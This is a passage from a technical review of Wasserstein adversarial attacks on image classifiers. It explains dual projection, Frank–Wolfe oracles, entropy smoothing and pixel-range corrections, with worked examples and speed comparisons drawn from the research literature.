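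$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&1.0\\-0.6&1.0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.0\\-0.6&1.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second pixel has no mass, so the second row of the plan is zero for every value of the dual variable. The largest absolute entry of $G$ is 1.0 and the largest pixel value is 1, so the upper bound is $(2\times1.0+1)/1=3$.

| Step | Interval | $\lambda$ | First row of $G-\lambda C$ | Projected row | Cost minus budget | New interval |
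|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 1.5 | (0.4, −0.5) | (0.95, 0.05) | −0.2 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.75 | (0.4, 0.25) | (0.575, 0.425) | +0.175 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 1.125 | (0.4, −0.125) | (0.7625, 0.2375) | −0.0125 | 0.75 to 1.125 |

While both entries are positive, the second equals $0.8-\lambda/2$. It equals the budget at $\lambda=1.1$, where the row of $G-\lambda C$ is $(0.4,-0.1)$ and its projection is $(0.75,0.25)$. The attacked image is also $(0.75,0.25)$.

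The example also shows when mass moves at all. On the first step, mass can leave pixel $i$ for pixel $j$ only if

$$\eta\Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\Big)>\lambda C_{ij},$$

where the gradient is the normalised one. Here the left side is 1.6, so at any price from 1.6 upwards nothing moves. The bound of 3 is almost twice as high as it needs to be, but that costs bisection just one extra step. When a move fails this test, the projection sets its entry to exactly zero, unlike the exponential formula of projected Sinkhorn.

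Dykstra's algorithm is easier to understand in this light. For these two sets it amounts to gradient ascent on the same dual function, with the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\ \lambda+\frac{\langle\tilde\Pi,C\rangle-\delta}{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2}\Big\}.$$

In the example the denominator is 2, and each round removes a quarter of the remaining error in $\lambda$, so Dykstra's algorithm needs 33 rounds to get within 0.0001. The denominator is much larger on a real image. For a $10\times10$ image it is 330,000 if mass can move between any two pixels, so each round changes $\lambda$ very little. Bisection uses only the sign of the slope, so its speed does not depend on the denominator.

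### Cost, stopping and memory

Each bisection step sorts $n$ rows of $n$ entries, which takes $O(n^2\log n)$ time. Restricting transport to a $k\times k$ window reduces this to $O(nk^2\log k)$. With a $5\times5$ window, one step on a CIFAR-10 image sorts 3,072 lists of 25 numbers. A step of projected Sinkhorn has no logarithmic factor, but it has to evaluate the Lambert W function, and it was slower than a bisection step in most of the timings by Wu and colleagues.

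They stop the search when the interval is no wider than 0.0001 or the cost is within 0.0001 of the budget. Because the attack normalises the gradient, the upper bound usually lies between 2 and 3. Fifteen halvings shrink an interval of length 3 to 0.00009, and the searches in their experiments often ended after 15 steps. The search in the two-pixel example ends after 11 steps because the cost comes within 0.0001 of the budget first.

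A narrow interval for $\lambda$ can still leave a larger error in the cost, because many rows respond to $\lambda$ at once. If all 3,072 rows of a CIFAR-10 plan split their mass between staying and moving one pixel, a change of 0.0001 in $\lambda$ changes the total cost by about 0.15. That is 2% of the 7.68 units that a radius of 0.005 allows on a mid-grey photograph. In their appendix, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the final plan from the upper end of the interval, where the slope is negative and the plan is within the limit. This is safer to implement than their printed algorithm, which returns the plan from the last midpoint and can slightly exceed the limit. After the three steps in the table, the upper end gives a cost of 0.2375, which is allowed, and the lower end gives 0.425, which is not.

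Without local transport, the method would need too much memory for large photographs. Wu gives a size of roughly 28.1 GB for the full ImageNet plan, which corresponds to three separate plans, one per colour channel. Local transport makes the plan sparse, but graphics processors handle general sparse tables badly, so the method stores the plan as a dense table with $n$ rows and $k^2$ columns, padded with dummy entries where a window extends past the edge of the image. This table takes about 15 MB for ImageNet.

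In this layout, a graphics processor can sort, sum and clip all the rows in parallel. Column sums are harder to compute because the mass arriving at one pixel is spread over up to $k^2$ rows. Bisection doesn't use them, and the attack computes them only once per PGD step, to build the image for the network. The repository *Code for Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* includes a small sparse-tensor package that users must install first. The code was written for PyTorch 1.5.1, released in 2020.

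### What "exact" covers

Dual projection finds the plan closest to $G$, up to the tolerance of the search, but that plan may not give the closest image. For example, with $x=(0.8,0.2)$, a budget of 0.1, and a gradient step of $(0,0.1)$ added to each row of the starting plan, the column sums of $G$ are $(0.8,0.4)$. The nearest image in the ball is $(0.7,0.3)$, but the nearest plan moves a mass of only 0.05 and gives $(0.75,0.25)$.

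This does not make the attack weaker in principle. The column sums are a linear function of the plan, and the allowed plans cover the whole ball. If moving in some direction inside the ball raises the loss, some change to the plan also raises it, so the two versions of PGD can converge only to the same set of images. To find the nearest image itself for their test on random $20\times20$ images, Wu and colleagues minimised the squared distance to the target by running PGD over plans, with a dual projection at every step.

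With exact projection, short steps do not stall as they do with projected Sinkhorn. Suppose the attacker wants to brighten the left pixel of $(0.8,0.2)$ and uses steps of 0.01 with a normalised gradient of $(1,-1)$. Each step moves 0.01 of mass from the right pixel to the left. After ten steps the image reaches $(0.9,0.1)$, the attacker's best point in the ball, and stays there.

An exact projection does not make the attack a global search. If the loss were concave in the pixels, it would also be concave in the plan, and PGD would find the worst image in the ball. The difference between two scores of a linear classifier is one such loss. For a deep network, PGD converges only to a stationary point, where no small allowed change raises the loss. Local transport narrows the search further, since the projection is exact only among plans that stay inside the window.

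The comparison with projected Sinkhorn also changes both the projection and the gradient step. Wu and colleagues used the sign of the gradient for the Sinkhorn attack, as in the original, but kept the relative sizes of the gradient entries in their own attack. Hu and colleagues had found that the sign step alone weakens the attack a lot, so the exact projection probably accounts for only part of the gap in attack strength.

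*Mind the box* (2021) provides a cleaner test for ℓ1 attacks. It ran the same PGD attacks both with the exact projection onto the images that satisfy the ℓ1 limit and the pixel range, and with an approximation that also stays inside this set. The approximation tends to land closer to the original image, much as projected Sinkhorn does. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower accuracy under attack in almost all cases. This projection takes $O(d\log d)$ time for $d$ pixel values, the same as projecting onto the ℓ1 ball alone.

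### Projections published since 2020

Later work has mostly looked for faster projections for special cases. The attack in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* runs PGD on flows between neighbouring pixels, which involves far fewer unknowns than a transport plan. An MNIST digit has 1,512 pairs of neighbouring pixels, while its full transport plan has 614,656 entries. The Wasserstein distance equals the smallest total flow that turns one image into the other, so the limit on transport becomes an ℓ1 limit on the flows. With the added condition that no pixel turns negative, standard convex solvers can compute the projection.

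This saving requires a different distance. Flows travel only along rows and columns, so a diagonal step has length 2 instead of 1.41. At the same radius, the resulting ball lies inside the one that Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use, so an attack found this way is valid in both. A classifier that withstands the attack could still fail on images that are in the larger ball only because diagonal steps are shorter there. The method also requires $p=1$, while dual projection accepts any cost matrix that is zero on the diagonal and positive elsewhere.

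In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) attack classifiers of heartbeat recordings. In one dimension the distance has a simple formula, the one that gave 4.5 for greying the six-pixel row. Their projection repeatedly moves the attacked series down the gradient of this distance until the series is inside the ball. They acknowledge that it stops at the first allowed point it reaches, which need not be the nearest.

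Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the error matters. They first clip the series to an ℓ∞ ball to guide the search. Widening this ball raised the share of successful attacks at first, but beyond some point the share stopped rising, and on two of the datasets it visibly fell. A looser limit cannot weaken the strongest allowed attack, and they attribute the decline to a search space too large for their projection to find a good solution. The series have 96 to 160 time steps, so a full plan has at most 25,600 entries, which dual projection could easily handle if the values were first shifted to be non-negative.

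The projection in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) has a similar name but solves a different problem, because its ball surrounds the whole dataset instead of a single image. It moves every attacked image in a straight line towards an original, scaling all the changes by the same factor so that their average falls to the budget. An optimal transport solver should match the attacked images to the originals, but this took too much computation, so the experiments paired each image with its own attacked version.

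For images under the pixel-mass threat model, none of these methods replaces dual projection. Its main weakness is that it is hard to extend. As Wu explains, it is fast because a single multiplier leaves a row-by-row problem that can nearly be solved by formula. Capping each pixel's brightness adds a multiplier for each pixel, so a one-variable search is no longer enough.

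## Frank–Wolfe attacks that avoid projection

Dual projection makes each PGD step exact, but the step still leaves the ball and must be projected back. In the same 2020 paper, Wu and colleagues gave a second attack that never leaves the ball. It uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 and which other researchers had already applied to attacks under ℓp limits. Each step moves in a straight line from the current transport plan towards another allowed plan.

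### The Frank–Wolfe step

The attack searches over transport plans, as dual projection does. At step $t$ the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the plan, reverses its sign to get $H=-\nabla_\Pi\ell$, and solves

$$\hat\Pi=\arg\min_{\Pi\ge0}\ \langle\Pi,H\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pi\mathbf 1=x,\quad\langle\Pi,C\rangle\le\delta.$$

The subroutine that solves this problem is the linear minimisation oracle. Its answer is the plan that would raise the loss most if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. The attacker then averages it with the current plan:

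$$\Pi^{(t+1)}=(1-\eta_t)\,\Pi^{(t)}+\eta_t\,\hat\Pi,\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{t+1}.$$

Averaging two plans keeps the row sums and averages the transport costs, so the average is always an allowed plan and the Wasserstein ball is convex. For example, averaging the rows $(0.75,0.25)$ and $(1,0)$ with equal weights gives $(0.875,0.125)$. If moving a unit of mass costs 1, the transport cost is 0.125, halfway between 0.25 and 0.

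The weight is 1 at the first step, so the oracle's output fully replaces the starting plan. The next weights are 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. After $T$ steps, the plan found at step $t$ makes up a share $2t/(T(T+1))$ of the total. In a 40-step attack the last plan counts for 4.9% and the first for 0.12%, so the early plans, which come from gradients at or near the original image, contribute little. The schedule is fixed in advance, whereas PGD needs a tuned step size.

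For ℓp balls, the oracle has a closed-form solution. For an ℓ∞ ball, it changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, and for an ℓ1 ball, it puts the whole change of $\varepsilon$ on the pixel with the largest absolute gradient. For a Wasserstein ball, the oracle must solve a linear program with one unknown per entry of the transport plan, and general solvers are too slow for this.

### The dual of the linear problem

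Putting a price $\lambda\ge0$ on transport, as in dual projection, gives the Lagrangian $\langle\Pi,H+\lambda C\rangle-\lambda\delta$. The remaining constraints apply to each row separately, so each pixel sends its mass wherever $H_{ij}+\lambda C_{ij}$ is smallest. The dual problem is therefore

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \ -\lambda\delta+\sum_i x_i\min_j\,(H_{ij}+\lambda C_{ij}).$$

$H_{ij}$ is lower when the attacker gains more from mass arriving at pixel $j$, and $\lambda C_{ij}$ is the penalty for moving it there from pixel $i$. As in dual projection, the best $\lambda$ has an upper bound, above which the penalty for any move outweighs the gain. The bound is twice the largest absolute entry of $H$, divided by the smallest cost between different pixels. With a normalised gradient and neighbouring pixels one unit apart, it equals 2.

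The dual function is piecewise linear, and bisection on its slope quickly finds the maximum. The difficulty is recovering a transport plan from the dual solution.

### Why the price does not determine the plan

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pixels. Let $x=(1,0)$, let moving a unit of mass between the pixels cost 1, and let the budget be $\delta=0.5$. The first row of $H$ is $(1,-1)$, so the attacker wants mass on the second pixel. That pixel is empty, so the attacker only chooses how much mass to move from the first. The best plan moves 0.5, which uses the whole budget.

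The dual function is $-\tfrac12\lambda+\min\{1,\lambda-1\}$. It rises with slope ½ until $\lambda=2$ and then falls with slope −½, so the best price is 2. At that price the first row of $H+\lambda C$ is $(1,1)$. Staying and moving are equally good, and every split $(\alpha,1-\alpha)$ minimises the Lagrangian:

- $\alpha=0.5$ is the correct plan.
- $\alpha=1$ moves nothing, which is allowed but useless.
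- $\alpha=0$ moves everything, at twice the budget.

(The paper's appendix has the labels for the last two cases the wrong way round.)

When the budget constraint's multiplier is positive, the optimal plan must use the whole budget, and this extra condition forces $\alpha=0.5$ in the example. On a real image, however, applying the condition means solving a linear system in some of the plan's entries, which is poorly suited to GPUs. The approach is also fragile. If rounding error turns the row $(1,1)$ into $(1+\xi,1-\xi)$ for a tiny $\xi>0$, the unique minimizer sends all the mass to the right.

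Ties like this are normal. As $\lambda$ rises, the transport cost of the best plan drops each time a pixel switches where it sends its mass, and the budget nearly always lies between the costs before and after one of these drops. The effect is usually smaller on a photograph than on a two-pixel image, because each drop typically involves a single pixel. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 photograph with a budget of 7.68 units, moving one value of 0.5 by one pixel uses 6.5% of the budget.

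In principle, a simple fix is to keep the plans from both ends of the bisection interval, one over budget and one under, and take the weighted average whose transport cost equals the budget. In the example, one plan moves everything and the other moves nothing, and equal weights give the correct split. Wu and colleagues instead changed the problem so that each value of the multiplier has exactly one optimal plan.

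### Softening the choice with entropy

They added a small entropy term to the linear objective:

$$\min_{\Pi\ge0}\ \langle\Pi,H\rangle+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij},$$

with the same constraints. For a fixed $\lambda$, setting the derivative with respect to $\Pi_{ij}$ to zero, with a multiplier $\nu_i$ for the sum of row $i$, gives $H_{ij}+\lambda C_{ij}+\gamma(\log\Pi_{ij}+1)=\nu_i$. Solving for $\Pi_{ij}$ and scaling each row to its required sum yields

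$$\Pi_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{e^{-(H_{ij}+\lambda C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{-(H_{ik}+\lambda C_{ik})/\gamma}}.$$

This is a softmin. It divides a pixel's mass among all destinations but gives nearly everything to those with the smallest $H_{ij}+\lambda C_{ij}$. With $\gamma=0.001$, a destination that is worse than the best one by 0.01 gets $e^{-10}$ times as much mass, or about 0.00005. With $S_i$ as the denominator for row $i$, the dual function becomes smooth:

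$$\gamma\sum_{x_i>0}x_i\log\frac{x_i}{S_i}-\lambda\delta.$$

As $\gamma$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the earlier dual. Its slope is again the plan's transport cost minus the budget.

In the two-pixel example, the share of mass that moves is now $1/(1+e^{(\lambda-2)/\gamma})$. For the original budget of 0.5 the best price is still 2, and the formula gives the correct row $(0.5,0.5)$. If the budget is 0.25 instead, the unsoftened dual also has its peak at $\lambda=2$, so the price alone cannot tell the two budgets apart. The softened version can, because a share of 0.25 requires $e^{(\lambda-2)/\gamma}=3$, or

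$$\lambda=2+\gamma\ln3\approx2.0011,$$

and the plan's first row is $(0.75,0.25)$, which is also the exact answer to the linear problem.

| $\lambda$ | First row of the plan | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9950 | (0.007, 0.993) | 0.993 |
| 1.9980 | (0.119, 0.881) | 0.881 |
| 2.0000 | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.500 |
| 2.0011 | (0.750, 0.250) | 0.250 |
| 2.0050 | (0.993, 0.007) | 0.007 |

The whole transition happens within about 0.01 of $\lambda=2$, so small errors in $\lambda$ matter. The search stops when the interval is 0.0001 wide. Near the solution, an error of that size changes the moved mass by about 0.019, or 7.5% of the budget. In the two-pixel example for dual projection, the same error changed the moved mass by only 0.00005. It is therefore more important here to compute the final plan from the upper end of the interval, where the transport cost is within budget.

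The steep transition is also why Wu and colleagues did not use Newton's method, although this dual has a simple second derivative. The smoothed function is still nearly piecewise linear, so a Newton step can overshoot, and in some of their runs the method failed to converge, whereas bisection halves the interval at every step.

### Why entropy does less harm here

Projected Sinkhorn also adds entropy, and there it blurs the image and wastes most of the budget. The difference lies in what the entropy term competes with. Write $\Pi_{ij}=x_ip_{ij}$, where $p_{ij}$ is the share of pixel $i$'s mass that goes to pixel $j$. Apart from a constant, row $i$ of the new objective is

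$$x_i\Big(\sum_j p_{ij}H_{ij}+\gamma\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}\Big).$$

The pixel's mass multiplies both terms, so their balance does not depend on how thinly the mass is spread. In projected Sinkhorn it does, so larger images need a much smaller $\gamma$. The Frank–Wolfe attack used $\gamma=0.001$ for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Using the same value also relies on normalising the gradient, which does not change the solution of the linear problem. Without normalisation, $\gamma$ would have a different effect on every image.

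The oracle only has to find a good direction, whereas a projection sometimes has to return the image it received, which a plan that spreads mass everywhere cannot do. A pixel that gains nothing by moving its mass sends a fraction of about $e^{-\lambda/\gamma}$ to each neighbour, which is $e^{-100}$ at $\lambda=0.1$. The blur would return only if $\lambda$ fell to around $\gamma$, which could happen if the budget were generous and nearly all gradient entries were tiny compared with the largest.

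Projected Sinkhorn needs more iterations as $\gamma$ shrinks, but the bisection does not slow down. The softmin stays stable with the usual remedy for overflow, which is to factor the largest exponent out of the sum before exponentiating. Wu cites proofs that the error from adding entropic regularization to a linear program decays exponentially in $1/\gamma$.

The feasibility check on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.5$ supports this account. Before pixel values were corrected, the Frank–Wolfe images were at an average distance of 0.428 from the originals, compared with 0.493 for exact projection and 0.110 for projected Sinkhorn. The entropy term may explain part of the unused budget. Averaging plans probably explains some of it too, because one plan can move mass left to right and another right to left, and both moves count towards the transport cost although they cancel in the image.

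### Speed of the three methods

Wu and colleagues timed one iteration of each inner algorithm on a P100 graphics card. An iteration of dual projection was 5 to 7 times faster than one of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about twice as fast on ImageNet. An iteration of the Frank–Wolfe oracle was 2 to 3 times faster than one of dual projection, because it uses a softmin instead of sorting.

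The number of iterations widens the gap. Both bisection methods usually stopped after 15 steps, while projected Sinkhorn needed 33 to 92 at the largest $\gamma$ tested on each dataset. Multiplying the two ratios gives a rough speed-up for a complete projection or oracle call:

| Dataset | Sinkhorn iterations | Dual projection vs Sinkhorn | Frank–Wolfe oracle vs Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80 to 92 | 27 to 43 times faster | 53 to 129 times faster |
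| CIFAR-10 | 33 | 11 to 15 times faster | 22 to 46 times faster |
| ImageNet | 42 to 43 | about 6 times faster | 11 to 17 times faster |

These figures leave out the gradient computation that every attack needs at each step, so the speedup for a complete attack is smaller. They also make projected Sinkhorn look better than it should, because its settings with the fewest iterations are its least accurate.

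The ranking depends partly on the hardware. On an RTX 2080 Ti, an ImageNet iteration of projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster than one of dual projection, but took at least twice as long as one of the oracle. Dual projection would still finish before projected Sinkhorn because it needs about a third as many iterations. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both newer methods were faster than projected Sinkhorn on either card.

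The time saved determines what is feasible in adversarial training. If the ratios in the table held on a Titan X, the Frank–Wolfe oracle would replace 3.3 to 4.4 hours of projections per pass through the CIFAR-10 training set with 4 to 12 minutes of oracle calls.

### When to use which

PGD with dual projection is the better choice for testing a classifier, where the strongest attack matters most. It lowered the accuracy of ordinary classifiers by at most about four percentage points more than Frank–Wolfe did. Wu and colleagues attributed this gap to the entropy error and to the default weights $2/(t+1)$, which they had not tuned. PGD also converged slightly faster with a well-chosen step size, but finding that step size took several trials.

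Frank–Wolfe suits adversarial training and quick tests because it makes most of its progress in the first few iterations and has no step size to choose. It has also been used to train robust models.

A careful evaluation should run both Frank–Wolfe and PGD. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against projected Sinkhorn, Frank–Wolfe was stronger than PGD by up to one point. On an MNIST classifier trained the same way, it became much weaker than PGD once the images had to stay within the pixel range.

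There is little reason to use projected Sinkhorn except to reproduce earlier results, or in the version by Hu and colleagues, which includes the pixel range as a constraint in the projection.

### Later projection-free attacks

*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compared plain Frank–Wolfe with two variants, under ℓp rather than Wasserstein limits. The momentum variant averages gradients over time, and the away-step variant can also reduce the weight of a bad earlier solution. Neither clearly beat the plain method. Away steps were also hard to run on many images at once, and in a Wasserstein attack they would require storing the earlier transport plans, at about 15 MB each for an ImageNet photograph.

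Their comparison with PGD is less convincing. Under an ℓ1 limit of 64/255 on CIFAR-10, ten Frank–Wolfe steps lowered a residual network's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08%, while PGD lowered it only to 94.19% and took about 100 times as long. But PGD changed an average of 2,957 of the 3,072 values in each image. Sign steps would produce this pattern, and they use an ℓ1 budget inefficiently, much as they do a Wasserstein budget, so PGD's weak result may be due to its step rather than its projection. For a vision transformer, the only results that show a sizeable advantage for Frank–Wolfe are identical to the residual network's, which suggests a copying error.

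Other attacks avoid projecting onto the Wasserstein ball by minimising the Wasserstein distance instead of bounding it. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, alter the internal features of a decoder, a network that generates images. They minimise the distance to the original image, approximated by Sinkhorn iterations, while keeping the altered image misclassified. If a step makes the classifier correct again, the method moves part of the way back along a straight line to the last misclassified point, which requires no transport computation.

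On 90 MNIST images and a non-robust classifier, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.08, compared with 1.49 when the same method minimised the ℓ2 distance. Against a classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.19. The attack works only on images that the decoder can produce. It could not use the Wasserstein distance on ImageNet because the full transport plan was too large, and it did not restrict transport to a local window.

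Generators can also produce the altered image directly. In *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021) train one to fool the classifier while keeping the image's small patches, as a collection, similar to those of the original. Their distance ignores where each patch sits, so swapping the two halves of a picture adds little or no distance, although the same swap can be a very large change under the pixel-mass distance.

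On two adversarially trained ImageNet versions of the Inception-v3 network, this attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of images, and the Frank–Wolfe attack on 76% and 84%. The generator did not have to stay within any fixed distance of the original image, so the two attacks had no common budget. Its altered versions of one volcano photograph show one or more volcanoes of different sizes, shapes and positions. Its higher success rate is therefore due at least as much to the looser limit as to a better search.

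The attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) has a similar name but moves probability between whole images, so it is not an alternative to any of the methods above.

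## Keeping attacked images within the pixel range

A transport plan can stay within budget and still move so much mass to one pixel that it exceeds the maximum pixel value. The corrected definition of the Wasserstein ball excludes such images. Dual projection, the Frank–Wolfe attack and the original projected Sinkhorn do not enforce this upper limit when choosing a plan. Other attacks enforce it by clipping, which does not work here.

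### Why clipping breaks a Wasserstein attack

In an ℓp attack, clipping sets every value above 1 to 1 and every value below 0 to 0. The original pixel $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so clipping moves any out-of-range pixel closer to $x_i$. No entry of the perturbation $\delta$ grows in magnitude, so its ℓp norm doesn't increase and the clipped image stays in the ball.

A transport plan never produces negative pixels, so only the upper limit matters for a Wasserstein attack. Clipping at 1 removes the excess brightness, so the image has less mass than the original. Wu and colleagues note that the Wasserstein distance between the two is then undefined. Hu and colleagues normalise both images before measuring the distance, so it is still defined, but clipping can increase it.

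An attacker with a budget of 0.1 per unit of mass can move 0.3 from the first pixel of the row $(1,1,0,0,0,1)$ to the second, which uses the whole budget because the row has a mass of 3. Clipping the second pixel from 1.3 to 1 gives $(0.7,1,0,0,0,1)$, with a mass of 2.7. After normalisation, the first pixel's share of the mass is 0.259 instead of 0.333, and the other two white pixels have 0.370 each. Turning the original row into this one means moving 0.037 of the mass one place and another 0.037 five places, for a total cost of 0.222, more than twice the budget.

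Normalisation causes the increase because it spreads the missing mass over all the bright pixels, including distant ones. Scaling the row back to a mass of 3 doesn't help, because it multiplies every pixel by 1.11 and pushes both white pixels above 1 again.

Hu and colleagues found that clipping rarely pushed the original attack's images outside the ball, because the attack often used less than half of its budget. This had hidden the problem. With stronger attacks that reach the boundary of the ball, and the original Sinkhorn projection, clipping put images over budget by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases, though they don't give the dataset or radius for these figures. At a nominal radius of 0.1, these percentages would mean an average distance of 0.15 and occasional distances above 0.3. An attack that relies on clipping may therefore seem stronger partly because it uses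 a larger budget.

### A pixel limit inside the Sinkhorn iteration

Hu and colleagues' constrained Sinkhorn iteration projects directly onto the images that satisfy both limits. Projected Sinkhorn works with images divided by the mass of $x$, so the limit of 1 becomes

$$z_j\le r,\qquad r=\frac{1}{\|x\|_1},$$

which is 0.01 for a digit with a mass of 100. (The paper prints $\|w\|_1$, the mass after the gradient step, but its own description requires the mass of the original.) The rest of the projection problem is unchanged.

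The new limit adds one dual variable $\phi_j\ge0$ per pixel. The formula for the plan stays the same, and the formula for the image becomes

$$z_j=w_j-\gamma(\beta_j+\phi_j).$$

With the other variables fixed, the best $\phi_j$ is

$$\phi_j=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{w_j-r}{\gamma}-\beta_j\Big\}.$$

If the pixel would end up below $r$ anyway, $\phi_j$ is zero. Otherwise it lowers the pixel to exactly $r$.

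The column step changes too. With $s_j$ again the sum of column $j$ before its own multiplier applies, the update is

$$\beta_j=\frac{w_j}{\gamma}-\phi_j-W\!\Big(\frac{s_j}{\gamma}\,e^{w_j/\gamma-\phi_j}\Big).$$

This is the old update with $w_j$ lowered by $\gamma\phi_j$. For a pixel at the limit, solving for $\beta_j$ and $\phi_j$ together is simpler. The plan must deliver exactly $r$ to such a pixel, so $s_je^{\beta_j}=r$, which gives $\beta_j=\log r-\log s_j$ without the Lambert W function.

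The printed pseudocode computes both versions of $\beta$ but uses the simpler one only where $\phi<0$, which never happens because the previous line sets negative values to zero. The condition should presumably be $\phi>0$. As printed, the loop alternates between updating $\beta$ and $\phi$. Each update still raises the dual function, but the loop never uses the shortcut.

A two-pixel image with values 0.857 and 0.571 normalises to $x=(0.6,0.4)$, with pixel limit $r=0.7$. Suppose the budget is $\varepsilon=0.2$ and the gradient step gives $w=(0.9,0.1)$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the original iteration converges to $(0.788,0.212)$, and clipping this image would remove 0.088 of the mass. The constrained iteration converges to $(0.7,0.3)$, with $\phi=(3.06,0)$, and preserves all the mass.

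Two tests decide when the loop may stop:

$$W_{\text{over}}=\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}-\varepsilon,\qquad \Delta\ell_1=\Big|1-\sum_j z_j\Big|.$$

Attacks use the strict thresholds of $0.01\varepsilon$ and 0.01, and adversarial training uses the looser ones. The pixel limit doesn't need its own test, because each pass updates $\phi$ after $\beta$, so $z_j=\min\{w_j-\gamma\beta_j,\,r\}$ and no pixel ever exceeds $r$. Early in the run, this works much like clipping and can leave the image with too little total mass. The mass check then keeps the loop going until other pixels have taken up the missing mass.

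Projecting with the extra constraint takes more iterations. On a standard MNIST classifier and a P100 graphics card, attacking the whole test set took 34 minutes with the original projection and 78 minutes with the constrained one. Reusing the dual variables between PGD steps cut the constrained time to 38 minutes, 12% more than the original. Hu and colleagues' stronger attack, which uses a longer ℓ2 step, also took 38 minutes.

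The CIFAR-10 script, *attack_cifar_baseline.py*, uses the constrained projection by default and leaves clipping on, although clipping should have almost nothing left to remove. Another preset combines the original projection with clipping, which brings back the old problem. A separate switch also selects the original projection, but the preset resets it unless the user passes an override flag as well. Comparing results from this code therefore requires knowing which preset produced them.

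### Correcting the plan at the end

Wu and colleagues leave the search alone and correct the final transport plan. With $G$ as the plan that the attack ends on, they solve

$$\min_{\Pi\ge0}\ \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}(\Pi_{ij}-G_{ij})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\mathbf 1=x,\quad \Pi^\top\mathbf 1\le\mathbf 1,\quad \langle\Pi,C\rangle\le\delta.$$

They call this a capacity-constrained projection, because the new condition $\Pi^\top\mathbf 1\le\mathbf 1$ limits how much mass each pixel can receive.

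The condition links the rows of the plan, which dual projection could otherwise treat separately. The method separates them again by adding a multiplier $\mu_j\ge0$ on mass arriving at pixel $j$, alongside the multiplier $\lambda$ on transport. For fixed multipliers, applying the simplex routine to each row of the matrix with entries $G_{ij}-\lambda C_{ij}-\mu_j$ gives the best plan. The slope of the dual function in $\lambda$ is still the transport cost minus the budget. Its slope in $\mu_j$ is the sum of column $j$ minus 1, the amount by which pixel $j$ exceeds white.

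The solver alternates between the two kinds of price:

1. Hold $\mu$ fixed and find $\lambda$ by bisection.
2. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and take 10 to 20 gradient steps on $\mu$, with Nesterov acceleration, which carries over part of the previous step's movement into the next.

After a few hundred rounds, pixel values stay within the limit to about the third decimal place. Wu and colleagues found this precise enough for valid images, though gradient ascent is slow to reach high precision.

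With 15 bisection steps and 15 gradient steps per round, 300 rounds would need 9,000 passes of the simplex routine over all the rows, while a whole 40-step PGD attack with dual projection needs about 600. The gradient steps also need column sums, which are awkward to compute in the plan's compact layout. Wu therefore recommends running the correction only once, after the attack.

A two-pixel example shows what this timing can lose. Let $x=(0.8,0.9)$ with a budget of 0.3, and suppose that the attacker wants the right pixel brighter. The attack moves 0.3 to the right and reaches $(0.5,1.2)$. The correction sets $\lambda=0$ and a price of 0.2 on the right pixel, which gives

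$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \Pi=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The corrected image is $(0.7,1.0)$. Its plan moves 0.2 to the right and 0.1 back to the left, so it still uses a budget of 0.3, although the image is only 0.1 away from the original. In a two-pixel image, the attacker has no better use for the other 0.2. In a photograph, the attacker could use it on other pixels, but the correction doesn't use the classifier's gradient, so it can't direct it anywhere useful. Constrained Sinkhorn avoids this problem because each new gradient already accounts for the full pixels, but it keeps the blur from the entropy term.

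The flow-based attack in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* rules out negative pixel values, but its projection does not by itself stop a pixel from exceeding the maximum value (white). An upper limit would be easy to state as a linear constraint on the flows, because a pixel's new value is its old value plus the inflow minus the outflow.

### What validity costs the attacker

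In their feasibility check on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.5$, Wu and colleagues also measured how far uncorrected attacks exceed the pixel range. The distances below are averages, and the other two columns give the largest values in the batch.

| Attack | Distance from original | Brightest pixel | Share of mass above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with projected Sinkhorn, $\gamma=1/1000$ | 0.110 | 1.47 | 3.6% |
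| PGD with dual projection | 0.493 | 4.12 | 15.8% |
| PGD with dual projection, corrected | 0.445 | 1.00 | below 0.0001% |
| Frank–Wolfe | 0.428 | 3.96 | 10.4% |
| Frank–Wolfe, corrected | 0.399 | 1.00 | below 0.0001% |

A pixel with a value of 4.12 has received at least 3.12 units more than it sent away. MNIST digits are especially prone to exceeding the pixel range because many of their pixels are already white and have no room for more mass. Projected Sinkhorn exceeds the limit less because it moves less mass. Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct its images, so their comparisons include images that exceed the limit, which makes the attack look stronger than it is.

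The correction makes the attacks weaker. These are the accuracies of ordinary classifiers, in per cent:

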